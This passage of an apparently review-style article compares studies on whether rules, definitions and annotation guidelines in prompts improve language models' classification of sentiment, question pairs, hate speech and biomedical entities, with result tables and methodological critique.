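On question pairs, rules lowered the scores of all five Flan-T5 models, with and without exemplars. The losses didn't shrink steadily with size. Without exemplars, Flan-T5-Large lost 9.7 points, XL 3.6 and XXL 8.1. Exemplars reduced every model's loss, and XL's fell to 0.3 points.

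ChatGPT, the exception, gained. It may have been the only one of these models capable enough to use a list of 53 rules, but it was also weak at this task. With the bare prompt, it scored 74.8, below the 77.5 of Flan-T5-Base, which has 250 million parameters. With rules and exemplars it reached 80.1, still well below the 87.9 that XL achieved with neither. The rules may have helped ChatGPT because its standard for "the same meaning" differed from the one behind the labels, whereas the better Flan-T5 models had less to gain from them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the most capable of these six models was also one of the lowest-scoring on this task.

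The longer rules that ChatGPT wrote widened the gap between the models. Compared with exemplars alone, they lowered Flan-T5-Large's score by 11.8 points and Flan-T5-XXL's by 7.6, but raised ChatGPT's by 4.2. The human-written rules lowered the two Flan-T5 scores by 4.1 and 2.4 points and raised ChatGPT's by 2.8.

Luz de Araujo and Roth also looked for the individual texts that models most often got wrong without rules and right with them (fixed), or the reverse (broken), counting over all models and prompt types. Among the question pairs in the suite, the one most often fixed tests whether a model disregards an irrelevant opening sentence. In the one most often broken, the opening sentences matter, for instance because they describe different injuries. A model that had learned from the list to ignore opening sentences would get the first pair right and the second wrong. This fits the suspicion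 that the long list pushes models towards answering "same".

The texts with the most fixes mostly had no breaks, and those with the most breaks mostly had no fixes. So the rules tended to move different models in the same direction on these texts, even where the researchers could find no rule that explained the change. The researchers picked the most extreme cases, so the same consistency may not hold for the other texts.

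### Hate speech

The clearest trend with model size in the experiment is on hate speech. Without exemplars, the effect of rules increases at every step from Flan-T5-Base to XXL on both tweet collections. The two collections share a test suite and a list of rules, so their results are not independent. The trend also doesn't extend to ChatGPT, which is outside the Flan-T5 family and gained less from rules than XXL on both collections.

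Exemplars improved the scores of XL, XXL and ChatGPT on both collections, but XL's gain of 0.4 points on the Davidson tweets (p = 0.13) and ChatGPT's gain of 1.2 points on the Founta tweets (p = 0.08) were not statistically significant. The smaller models had mixed results. Flan-T5-Base, for example, lost 5.3 points on the Davidson tweets and gained 2.3 on the Founta tweets.

The Davidson scores are not very informative for the mid-sized models. Only about 5% of those tweets are labelled hateful, so a model that called every tweet hateful would have an F1 of about 9.5. It would also pass the 18 hateful behaviours among HateCheck's 29, which gives a G of 16.5. Flan-T5-Large and XL scored only slightly better, between 20.7 and 21.8 under every prompt. Changes of less than a point at this level are almost no evidence of whether a model can use rules. Only XXL and ChatGPT show a substantial benefit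 on these tweets.

The largest gain in the table is more convincing. On the Founta tweets, rules raised XXL's G from 36.8 to 47.9, and better results on the test suite can't account for all of it. If XXL passed at least 70% of HateCheck without rules, its F1 on the tweets was at most 25. With that F1, even a perfect suite score would give a G of only 40. The rules must therefore have helped XXL classify the tweets, so they did more than supply answers to the suite.

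The rules may have helped by making models less likely to label rude language hateful. Eleven of the 29 rules describe cases that are not hateful, such as profanity not aimed at a protected group. In one tweet, the writer swears while admitting to having given up on an assignment. ChatGPT labelled it correctly only when it had the rules, noting that the profanity wasn't hateful. The rules also caused some new errors. ChatGPT classified a joke about somebody's aunt as hate speech because it took "auntie" to be a protected group.

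If the rules worked this way, they mostly conveyed the annotators' convention. Even a very capable model could need that information, which would also explain why the results for hate speech don't follow the pattern for sentiment.

### The average without reading comprehension

The study's averages count hate speech twice and include reading comprehension. To show how much this matters, the table compares the change from adding the full list of rules under the study's weighting and under an alternative. The alternative drops reading comprehension, averages the two hate-speech results, and weights the three classification tasks equally.

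| Model | Without exemplars: five pairings | Without exemplars: three tasks | With exemplars: five pairings | With exemplars: three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Small | −1.3 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Flan-T5-Base | −1.8 | −1.6 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Flan-T5-Large | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| Flan-T5-XL | +0.2 | −0.9 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | +1.9 | +0.7 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
| ChatGPT | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.6 | +1.0 |

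(The figures for five pairings differ slightly from the averages in the previous section, which also include the prompts with some rules left out.)

With exemplars, the main result holds, as rules still lower the average for the three smallest models and raise it by about one point for the others. Without exemplars, rules now lower XL's average and no longer improve ChatGPT's. The claim that rules help models of 3 billion parameters and above in classification therefore depends on including exemplars in the prompt and on combining tasks with conflicting results.

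Reading comprehension distorts the effect of exemplars much more. ChatGPT's 10.7-point average gain from exemplars is the mean of these changes:

- sentiment: −1.7
- question pairs: +2.5
- hate speech, Davidson tweets: +4.9
- hate speech, Founta tweets: −1.8
- reading comprehension: +49.8 (from 14.4 to 64.2)

The mean gain on the four tasks other than reading comprehension is about +1.0. The much larger gain on reading comprehension is probably due to format. On that dataset, an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so a correct reply in a full sentence scores zero. The exemplars show that the expected answer is a word or short phrase.

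On the same four classification pairings, exemplars changed the average by −0.4 points for Flan-T5-Small, +1.0 for Base, +0.8 for Large, +0.2 for XL and +3.7 for XXL. The effect did not change steadily with model size. Exemplars lowered the sentiment score of four of the six models, perhaps because the "neutral" label was missing.

### What the models did with the request for reasons

ChatGPT gave reasons when prompted for them, and Zephyr's sample outputs also include reasons. Flan-T5 XXL either omitted them or copied out the list of rules instead, and the smaller Flan-T5 models always omitted them. For most of the Flan-T5 models, this part of the experiment therefore measures the effect of adding an instruction that the model doesn't follow.

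On sentiment, with rules and exemplars in the prompt, asking for reasoning raised Flan-T5-Large's score by about 5 points, even though the model wrote none. The gain must have come from the changed wording and layout of the prompt, including placeholders in the exemplars where the applicable rules and the reasons would go. Since this changed the score more than the rules themselves had, some of the gains and losses from rules may also be effects of layout.

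ChatGPT did write reasons, and in the same condition its sentiment score fell by 9.7 points, or by 14.3 in the study's first version.

In the Flan-T5 family, the request caused large drops in average score mostly by lowering reading comprehension scores. Without exemplars, it lowered Flan-T5-Large's average by 12.5 points, and that model's reading comprehension score fell from 87.4 to 28.9. On the four classification pairings, the average change for each of the five Flan-T5 models was between −1.2 and +1.1 points, while for ChatGPT it was −9.5 in the first version's scores. With exemplars, Flan-T5-XXL also lost 3.6 points on classification, possibly because it sometimes copied the rules. Of these six models, ChatGPT therefore showed the clearest harm to classification, and it was the one that did what the prompt asked.

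Some of ChatGPT's losses came from truncated responses. Luz de Araujo and Roth limited the answer in the classification tasks to 20 tokens and allowed another 150 for the reasons. With rules and exemplars, 17.3% of ChatGPT's sentiment responses reached the limit. For a pair of questions about whether a gigabyte has 1,000 or 1,024 megabytes, ChatGPT listed 50 of the 53 rules and ran out of space before giving a label. If 17.3% of answers became errors and the rest stayed as accurate as before, a score of 89 would fall to about 74, so truncation could account for much of the loss. It doesn't account for all of it, because the score on completed responses was higher but still below the score without the request for reasons.

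Another weakness is that the exemplars contained placeholders instead of actual reasons for ChatGPT to imitate. ChatGPT copied these placeholders in about 4% of sentiment cases. The experiment therefore tested only a bare request for reasons with a tight length limit, and a prompt with good worked explanations might have done better.

ChatGPT could also have lost points by choosing the wrong rules. It identified the applicable rule more often than chance, but doing so was only weakly correlated with passing the test case. In the three classification tasks, the correlation across individual cases was between 0.12 and 0.27. The researchers conclude that attention to the wrong rules explains only part of the harm.

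They also read 40 of ChatGPT's explanations, ten from each suite, and judged 21 correct: seven for hate speech, seven for reading comprehension, four for sentiment and three for question pairs. In ten cases ChatGPT cited rules that didn't fit the text. For "Brianna is a white cat", it cited the rules on race, religion, nationality and sexual orientation, though it still gave a sensible answer of "neutral". In five cases the reasoning was faulty. For example, ChatGPT labelled "All gay people like them are amazing" as hateful because it treated "them" as a slur.

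Every correct explanation came with a correct answer, but so did 70% of the flawed ones. For example, ChatGPT got a question pair about "he" and "she" right while also citing an irrelevant rule about "more" and "less". Forty cases are too few for precise rates, but they are enough to show that flawed explanations often accompanied correct answers. The explanations are therefore a poor guide to which predictions the request for reasons had made wrong.

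## Experiments that change the definition of hate speech on the same texts

In Luz de Araujo and Roth's experiment, rules gave the larger Flan-T5 models their biggest gains on hate speech, perhaps because the rules conveyed the annotators' convention. A definition states that convention directly, in one paragraph instead of 29 rules. Researchers measure its effect by giving a model the same texts with prompts that differ only in the definition. As with rules, the score may change because of the definition's length or phrasing rather than its meaning.

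A model that receives no definition of hate speech still applies one learned in training. Xiong (2026), in *Which definition of hate speech*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined this default definition in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. Both models classified hateful content accurately and identified its targets well, but they wrongly applied the criterion about dominant groups to almost all hostile speech. The experiments in this section therefore compare a supplied definition with the model's default one. If the default already fits the labels well, a new definition can improve classification only a little and may make it worse.

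Early results were mixed. Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*, added definitions of the labels to prompts for gpt-3.5-turbo, the older text-davinci-003 and Flan-T5-Large, on three datasets. F1 rose in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset and fell in three. The biggest changes were on HateXplain, a set of social media posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal. Definitions raised gpt-3.5-turbo's F1 on this dataset from 39 to 49 but lowered text-davinci-003's from 45 to 37 and Flan-T5-Large's from 59 to 47. Without definitions, gpt-3.5-turbo often mistook offensive posts for hateful ones, but when given definitions it tended to mistake hateful posts for offensive ones.

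### Definitions assembled from parts

Definitions taken from different sources differ in many ways at once, so Melis and colleagues built their own from the elements of their taxonomy. Their base definition has four parts: the content, the malevolent intentions it conveys, the group or individual it targets, and the shared group characteristics that motivate it. They could vary this definition by spelling out a part, for instance by listing threats and calls for exclusion as malevolent intentions, or by adding something new, such as a list of characteristics, the possible consequences of hate speech, exceptions, or a note that hate can be implicit. Each part had the same wording wherever it appeared. They left two of the 14 elements out of the prompts: references to laws, and examples, which would have acted as exemplars.

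Melis and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Flan-T5-XL on HateCheck and two other datasets. The one called Dynamic here consists of texts that annotators wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers, and Measuring Hate Speech (MHS) contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Each of the three datasets supplied 3,901 texts, 68% of them hateful. They first tried nine definitions built from the basic parts. For each model and dataset, they then took the best detailed definition and added the remaining elements in eight combinations. The table gives macro-F1.

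| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of the nine basic definitions | Best of the eight with added elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama-3-8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| HateCheck | Mistral-7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 78.6 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5-XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
| Dynamic | Llama-3-8B | 72.1 | 73.9 | 73.4 | 74.2 |
| Dynamic | Mistral-7B | 56.1 | 53.8 | 57.3 | 62.2 |
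| Dynamic | Flan-T5-XL | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 | 63.8 |
| MHS | Llama-3-8B | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| MHS | Mistral-7B | 79.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| MHS | Flan-T5-XL | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 75.3 |

On HateCheck, Llama-3 scored 8.1 points lower when the prompt included the suite's own definition, and every other definition also left it below its score without a definition. Flan-T5-XL gained up to 4.1 points. Mistral improved on HateCheck only when the definition included the added elements, and its best definition contained the list of characteristics, the consequences and the note on implicit hate. On MHS, no definition improved Mistral's score.

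The two right-hand columns overstate how much definitions help, because they show the best of nine or eight attempts, chosen using the same texts on which they were scored. The dataset's own definition is a fairer test because nobody chose it for its score. It helped in four of the nine combinations, three of them with Flan-T5-XL, and hurt in the other five.

Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3's training data included HateCheck, which has been public for years. Flan-T5-XL is the only one of the three models that they know had not seen any of the datasets. Llama-3's large loss on HateCheck may therefore come from memorisation. If it had partly memorised the labels, it would do well without a definition, and a prompt that disturbed its recall could only lower its score. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, and Llama-3 also lost points on MHS.

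The wording of a definition matters as well as its content. According to Melis and colleagues, the MHS definition has exactly the same elements as their base definition, yet Llama-3 scored 74.2 with the MHS definition and 70.7 with the base definition. Adding or removing whole elements often changed its score by less than this 3.5-point difference.

### Missed hate and false alarms

A model's score can stay stable while the kinds of errors it makes change greatly. Without a definition, Llama-3 labelled too many harmless HateCheck sentences as hateful. Adding definitions increased these errors but reduced the number of hateful sentences it missed. Melis and colleagues grouped HateCheck's behaviours into broader types. The table shows the share of wrong answers for three of these types, with definitions that mention implicit hate, exceptions, or both. Under the exception, attacks on someone's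 personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech.

| Model | Type of case | No definition | Implicit hate | Exceptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Harmless sentences that resemble hate | 34.8% | 28.4% | 23.3% | 26.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Indirectly phrased hate | 18.8% | 15.7% | 27.1% | 21.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Misspelt hate | 20.8% | 19.8% | 29.2% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless sentences that resemble hate | 47.6% | 67.2% | 53.9% | 60.3% |
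| Llama-3-8B | Indirectly phrased hate | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Misspelt hate | 5.1% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 3.7% |

The added elements mostly helped with the cases they described. The exception cut Mistral's errors on harmless texts that resemble hate speech by a third, and the note on implicit hate reduced its errors on indirect hate. But the exception also made Mistral miss more real hate, including misspelt hate, which is unrelated to opinions. Adding the exception to the basic definition lowered Llama-3's error rate on the harmless texts from 60.0%, but the model made even fewer errors on them with no definition.

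The note on implicit hate reduced Llama-3's errors on both indirect and misspelt hate but raised them sharply on harmless sentences, which looks like a general shift towards answering "hateful". Such a shift would not explain Mistral's results as well, because the same note reduced its errors on all three types.

*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, compared seven definitions on HateCheck and scored them all against the suite's labels. Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%, but the share of harmless sentences it flagged as hateful ranged from 32% with a definition modelled on Reddit's policy to 47% with one from Croatian criminal law.

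The legal definition had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-7B. With this definition, the model flagged 21% of harmless sentences, its lowest rate, but missed 18% of hateful ones, compared with 3% to 9% under the other definitions. Llama-3 missed 2% with the same definition. A moderator therefore can't tell from a definition alone whether it will make a model stricter or more lenient.

Dragomir found that, under all seven definitions, Llama-3 misclassified most sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it. With a basic definition in the prompt, it classified only 3% of them correctly. The Reddit-style definition, which includes an instruction to consider context, gave the best result, 34%.

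### Twenty-eight comparisons with and without a definition

The most thorough test so far is *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, October 2026), which studied structured decision models. These models take a text, a question and a list of allowed answers, and return one answer with a score for each option. The paper tested six configurations: the hosted model Jev; four locally run models, Laya, Decider, Bespoke-Nimble and plain Qwen3.5-2B; and the larger Qwen3.5-4B. It also tested CoPE, which its developers had trained to apply written policies.

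The four datasets were Dynamic, MHS, HateXplain and HateCheck, each with between 1,924 and 4,120 test texts. One prompt contained a request for a classification and the names of the two labels. The other added the dataset's definition and a short description of each label, so the experiment measures the combined effect of these additions. To judge whether a difference could be due to the choice of texts, the researchers resampled the test set 10,000 times and computed the change in macro-F1 each time. They widened the resulting intervals to allow for the number of comparisons.

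Definitions produced a significant gain in eight of the 28 comparisons (seven models on four datasets), a significant loss in eight and an inconclusive result in twelve. The table shows the change in macro-F1 points, with the share of predictions that changed in brackets.

| Model | Dynamic | MHS | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.5 (8.7%) | −2.7 (10.6%) | +3.9 (7.9%) | +0.1 (2.8%) |
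| Laya | −4.4 (11.6%) | +1.1 (8.0%) | +2.7 (8.6%) | −2.8 (8.0%) |
| Decider | +3.3 (9.5%) | −1.0 (4.5%) | −4.7 (12.8%) | +5.8 (15.6%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +0.7 (19.1%) | −1.2 (7.1%) | +19.7 (27.9%) | +1.5 (6.3%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −7.2 (20.9%) | +4.1 (16.3%) | +10.3 (20.4%) | −0.8 (11.6%) |
| Bespoke-Nimble | +5.3 (21.2%) | +3.3 (19.3%) | −1.4 (6.3%) | −3.7 (16.0%) |
| CoPE | −2.3 (9.5%) | −1.9 (9.4%) | −1.8 (6.2%) | −2.1 (3.4%) |

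No model gained on all four datasets, and no dataset showed gains for every model. The definitions still changed up to 28% of a model's predictions on a dataset. The most changes and the largest gain both occurred with Qwen3.5-2B on HateXplain, where 22.4% of predictions went from wrong to right and 5.5% went from right to wrong. On Dynamic, about a fifth of Qwen3.5-4B's predictions changed, and almost twice as many became wrong as became right.

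Of the two Qwen3.5 models, the larger responded better to the definition on MHS and worse on the other three datasets. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that definitions help more as models grow.

Paschalides and colleagues also ran two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, but always gave them the definition and left them out of this comparison. The 28 comparisons therefore don't show whether the most capable models in the study needed the definition. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, a 2026 bachelor's thesis, tested three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters on HateCheck. It also found that definitions did not reliably improve small models' performance and sometimes reduced it.

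Definitions helped more when a label's meaning was unclear from its name. Paschalides and colleagues found that describing the labels roughly doubled Jev's scores when it had to classify a text by six kinds of hateful conduct, or decide whether the text attacked a group in general or one of its members. The descriptions made no difference when Jev had to identify the group, which it did almost perfectly either way. The label "women" is clear without a definition, but few readers could guess how a dataset separates "animosity" from "derogation". "Hate" falls between these cases because models already associate the word with a meaning, which may or may not match the dataset's.

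### A generic definition had much the same effect

In early runs, Paschalides and colleagues used the same generic definition for every dataset, one they had written themselves. They dropped it from the main analysis because no dataset's annotators had used it, so agreement with the annotators' labels couldn't show whether a model was applying the definition correctly. The results still help explain why definitions change scores.

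The generic and dataset-specific definitions moved the score in the same direction in 22 of the 28 combinations. The generic one would be expected to do clearly worse if a definition worked by conveying a dataset's particular convention. On HateXplain, the generic definition raised the score more than the dataset-specific one for Qwen3.5-2B (23.6 points against 19.7), Qwen3.5-4B (11.0 against 10.3) and Jev (5.3 against 3.9). However, HateXplain's annotation instructions are unpublished, so its "specific" definition was a stand-in adapted from Davidson and colleagues. On Dynamic and HateCheck, where the definitions came from published guidelines, both definitions also had much the same effect on most models.

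MHS is the exception. The generic definition raised Qwen3.5-2B's score by 17.5 points, while the dataset's own definition lowered it by 1.2. The dataset's definition raised the scores of Qwen3.5-4B and Bespoke-Nimble, and the generic one lowered them. The MHS definition is a single sentence about prejudice-driven, hostile language. The generic one is longer and excludes profanity, general insults and quoted attacks. Those exclusions may help a model that flags almost everything more than the definition the annotators read does.

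The researchers ran no significance tests on the generic definition, and all the definitions overlap in content. Still, the pattern resembles Luz de Araujo and Roth's finding that removing the applicable rule from a long list hardly changed the results. In both experiments, much of the effect seems to come from including this general kind of guidance in the prompt, and less from the details that differ between versions.

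### Splitting a definition into questions

A definition of hate speech usually combines several conditions, and a model may overlook one when judging them all at once. Paschalides and colleagues therefore asked about each condition separately and combined the answers with a fixed rule. For HateCheck, the two questions are whether the text targets a protected group, or someone for belonging to one, and whether it conveys abuse towards that target. The text is classified as hateful only if both answers are yes. "Death to all capitalists" is abusive, but capitalists are not a protected group, so it is classified as not hateful.

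MHS and HateXplain use similar pairs of questions. Dynamic needs three, about intent, target and type of conduct, and its rule is:

hateful = intent AND (support for a hateful entity OR (eligible target AND hostile conduct))

In the direct condition, the model gave a single verdict, but its prompt contained the same definition, rule and questions. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of how the model answers. It doesn't show how a prompt with these questions would compare with a short, simple one.

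Across ten models on Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain, splitting the definition significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck, which the researchers counted separately, it produced three losses and no gains. Neither commercial model gained significantly on any dataset. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 6.4 points on MHS and 5.6 on HateXplain, and GPT-6 Sol lost 5.7 on HateXplain. Both ran with reasoning switched off, so the results don't show how splitting the definition affects such models when they can reason through the conditions before classifying a text.

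The largest gain was 35.8 points, for Qwen3.5-2B on MHS. With direct answers, the model had labelled nearly every comment hateful and scored 22.0, whereas labelling every comment harmless would have scored 43.1. The questions removed 1,255 of its false alarms. In 96% of these, the model still classified the comment as abusive but answered that it didn't target anyone for an innate characteristic. The questions raised its score to 57.8, still far below the 80.1 that Decider, a model of about the same size, reached with direct answers.

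Joining questions with AND has this effect because a text is flagged only if the model answers yes to every question. If a model wrongly answers yes to each of two questions for 30% of harmless texts, and its answers are independent, it flags only 9% of those texts. But if it correctly answers yes to each question for 90% of hateful texts, under the same assumption it catches only 81% of them with two questions and 73% with three. Splitting a definition this way therefore helps a model that flags too many texts but hurts one that already misses hate speech.

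Laya, for example, found 55% of the hateful texts in Dynamic when it answered directly but only 28% with the questions, most often because it answered that the text was not intentional. Decider's recall on HateCheck fell from 76% to 17%. On the three main datasets, the commercial models instead found more of the hateful texts with the questions, but they also raised more false alarms. They may have answered yes too often when each question was asked on its own, but the datasets don't label the conditions separately, so nobody can check which answers were wrong.

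If splitting mainly makes a model more or less likely to answer "hateful", a simpler adjustment might have the same effect. The decision models score each possible answer and normally choose the one with the higher score. Paschalides and colleagues used 200 labelled texts to find a better cut-off for three of the models, then applied it to the direct answers. The questions beat this adjusted cut-off in one of nine comparisons, Laya on MHS, and did significantly worse in three. On HateXplain, the questions raised Laya's score from 73.3 to 77.5, while the new cut-off raised it to 79.5. Unlike the questions, the adjustment requires labelled data. The questions also record which condition decided each case, although that record is only as reliable as the model's answers.

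### Agreement with labels and adherence to a definition

All the scores above measure agreement with a dataset's labels. Paschalides and colleagues point out that this is not the same as adherence to a definition. The difference matters more when the labels don't closely follow the definition they are supposed to be based on.

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DefVerify*, found large gaps between hate-speech datasets' definitions and what models learned from their labels. They fine-tuned two small language models on each of six datasets, using the labels but not the definitions. They then tested the models on an extended version of HateCheck whose cases are tagged by target group, how they refer to the group, and what they incite. They used these tags to adjust the correct answers to each dataset's definition. For most of the datasets, the models failed on simple cases that the definition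 explicitly covered.

Khurana and colleagues read the MHS definition as including attacks on dominant groups, but models trained on MHS often missed attacks on men. Annotators had labelled one training comment that called men trash as hateful and two very similar ones as not hateful. A prompted model that applied the definition consistently would have to contradict at least one of those labels. Trained models also did no better on other datasets with similar definitions, though one would expect them to if the definitions had shaped the labels.

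Part of the gap comes from training. Dynamic excludes attacks on white people, but models trained on it flagged them anyway, perhaps because many of its hateful texts use the word "white" to assert superiority over others. Khurana and colleagues did not test prompted models, so they measured how well models learn a definition from labels rather than from a prompt.

The scores of the commercial models suggest that labels matter in prompting too. GPT-6 Sol reached a macro-F1 of 97.6 on HateCheck, which has carefully checked labels, but only 68.2 on MHS, where the 2-billion-parameter Decider scored 12 points higher. Decider probably did better because its threshold for calling something hateful happens to be closer to the annotators', not because it understands hateful comments better. On HateXplain, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the posts that annotators had labelled hateful, but only 49% of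 the posts it flagged had that label. Some of the other 51% may well be hateful under the definition in the prompt.

Testing directly whether a model follows the definition it is given requires texts whose correct labels change with the definition. *The Alignment of Large Language Models’ Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026), a Delft bachelor's thesis that Khurana co-supervised, used the tags in the extended HateCheck to label 3,634 sentences under each of six definitions. Two came from Bulgarian and Croatian law, two from the policies of Meta and Reddit, and two from a research framework. Bulgarian law doesn't list gender, disability or sexual orientation, so an attack on women is labeled "not hateful" under that definition.

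Adding a definition changed 7% to 10% of Flan-T5-XL's answers and 5% to 7% of Qwen2.5-3B's. With the Bulgarian definition, 91% of Flan-T5-XL's changes were corrections. Meta's long policy did worst, and only 38% of the changes it caused in Qwen were corrections. Flan-T5-XL's F1 rose under all six definitions, by 0.9 to 4.8 points. In the earlier experiment by Melis and colleagues, Flan-T5-XL without a definition gave the same answer in all three runs for only 70% of HateCheck sentences, so steadier answers could have explained part of its gain. Bunovska used no random sampling, which strengthens that result for this model.

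A high share of corrections doesn't prove that a model applied the definition. Both models initially flagged far too much, and under a narrow definition almost any move towards "not hateful" is a correction. Flan-T5-XL's rate of false alarms fell by 9 to 15 points under every definition, including the broad Croatian one, so a general drop in flagging probably explains much of the change. There is some evidence that Flan-T5-XL also followed the definitions, because its corrections were especially common for attacks on groups that the definition in the prompt left out. Qwen's corrections didn't show this pattern.

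The models followed the definition poorly even in the better case. With the Bulgarian definition in the prompt, Flan-T5-XL flagged as hate speech 54% of the sentences that the definition doesn't cover, down from 66% without it, and Qwen flagged 77%, down from 82%. Both models have about 3 billion parameters, and a more capable model may follow a changed definition much more closely.

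## Annotation guidelines and moderation policies given to models

Most of the definitions in those experiments were short, whereas human annotators usually work from a full guideline, often with worked examples. Social scientists call these guidelines codebooks, and online platforms call them policies. Putting the whole document in the prompt is closer to real use than listing one-line rules, and some of the resulting gains are much larger.

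### Marking diseases in medical abstracts

Kim, Islamaj and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators*, gave GPT-4o the guideline for the NCBI Disease Corpus, a set of 793 medical abstracts in which experts marked every mention of a disease. The model had to find and label each mention rather than classify a whole text. It marked where the mention began and ended and assigned one of four types: a specific disease, a class of diseases, a composite phrase naming several diseases, or a disease name used as a modifier, such as "breast cancer" in "breast cancer families". An answer counted only if its boundaries and type both matched the experts'.

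GPT-4o had an F1 of 36 out of 100 when given a brief task description and the names of the types. Adding the guideline raised the score to 46. The researchers then had GPT-4o compare its answers on five abstracts with the experts' and revise the guideline, which raised the score to 50. When a human expert made the revisions, the score reached 58.

Most of the gain came from learning the corpus's conventions. When the scoring ignored types and accepted any overlap with the experts' marks, GPT-4o scored 74 without the guideline and 78 with it, so it could already recognise most diseases. The guideline raised F1 from 14 to 42 on composite phrases but lowered it from 22 to 20 on disease classes. The human revision raised F1 on modifiers from 22 to 51 but lowered it on composite phrases from 42 to 7.

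*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, added two collections of abstracts. BC5CDR is annotated for chemicals and diseases, and BioRED for six entity types, including genes and species. The researchers ran each model with little or no reasoning and with extensive reasoning. The table gives F1 without and with the original guideline, on 100 abstracts per collection.

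| Collection | Model | Less reasoning: no guideline → guideline | More reasoning: no guideline → guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI Disease | GPT-5 | 40 → 69 | 46 → 73 |
| NCBI Disease | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 → 48 | 40 → 63 |
| NCBI Disease | DeepSeek | 8 → 29 | 31 → 55 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 72 → 78 | 80 → 85 |
| BC5CDR | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 → 70 | 68 → 76 |
| BC5CDR | DeepSeek | 55 → 57 | 58 → 64 |
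| BioRED | GPT-5 | 67 → 72 | 74 → 76 |
| BioRED | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 → 66 | 61 → 67 |
| BioRED | DeepSeek | 43 → 43 | 45 → 53 |

(For DeepSeek with more reasoning on BC5CDR, the paper's appendix gives 65 without the guideline instead of 58, which would turn the gain into a one-point loss.)

The guideline improved the score in 17 of the 18 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. With the guideline in the prompt, more reasoning gave a higher score in all nine pairs, but models with more reasoning also tended to score higher without it. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning ability is essential for this kind of work is therefore too strong. A better test is whether reasoning increased the gain from the guideline. With more reasoning, the average gain rose from 5 to 12 points for Gemini and from 8 to 13 for DeepSeek, but fell from 13 to 11 for GPT-5. GPT-5's weaker setting was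 low effort rather than no reasoning, which may be enough to apply a guideline.

The researchers left smaller models out of the main experiment after those models scored badly in a pilot. In the pilot, the guideline lowered Llama-3-8B's F1 from 10 to 7, hardly changed Gemma-3-12B's (from 16.2 to 15.6) and raised Gemma-3-27B's from 21 to 26. The difference between the two Gemma models, which belong to the same family, agrees with Luz de Araujo and Roth's finding that rules start to help above a certain size. But scores this low are weak evidence, and leaving out the models that failed makes guidelines look more reliable than they are.

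Revising the guideline had much smaller effects than adding it. The models used ten abstracts to find and fix their most frequent kind of error, which raised F1 by one to five points. One new rule was to mark conditions that appear in lists of symptoms. GPT-5 then correctly marked "microcephaly" and "short stature" in one abstract but wrongly marked "copper accumulation" in another.

### Rules that add information and rules that repeat it

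A model that knows a great deal of medicine can still get some cases wrong because some of the corpus's conventions are impossible to guess. Its annotators marked "tumor" as a disease because the medical vocabulary they used lists it as one, although the word could equally refer to a physical mass or a symptom. That vocabulary abbreviates myotonic dystrophy as "DM" because "MD" already stood for muscular dystrophy.

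A rule adds information for a given model if the model would often label the relevant cases differently without it. The requirement that a protest have at least three participants adds information, whereas "Typos are irrelevant to sentiment" repeats what almost any capable model already knows.

The protest example comes from Halterman and Keith (2025). *What is a protest anyway?* compares four codebooks used in real research. One counts labour strikes as protests and another explicitly excludes them, and the codebooks also differ on whether a protest must involve a large number of people. None of these definitions is more correct than the others, because each serves a different research purpose. Halterman and Keith distinguish between categories specified by name alone, by a dictionary definition, and by a definition stipulated for the project. Their example of the first is classifying film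 reviews as positive or negative. Rules can add little to that task because "positive" already means nearly what the annotators had in mind.

The biomedical results fit this distinction. With more reasoning, the guideline added 23 to 27 points on the NCBI corpus, where it is hard to tell from the names alone what labels like "modifier" and "disease class" cover. It added only 5 to 8 points on BC5CDR, where the labels are "chemical" and "disease". The two corpora differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

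A cleaner comparison uses the same texts with coarser and finer labels. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify what one political actor did to another in news reports. The codebook has 15 categories, which combine into four broader ones and then into two, cooperation and conflict. The table shows the average macro-F1.

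| Labels | Names only | Full codebook | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 20% |
| 4 | 59.7 | 80.8 | 52% |
| 15 | 45.7 | 63.3 | 32% |

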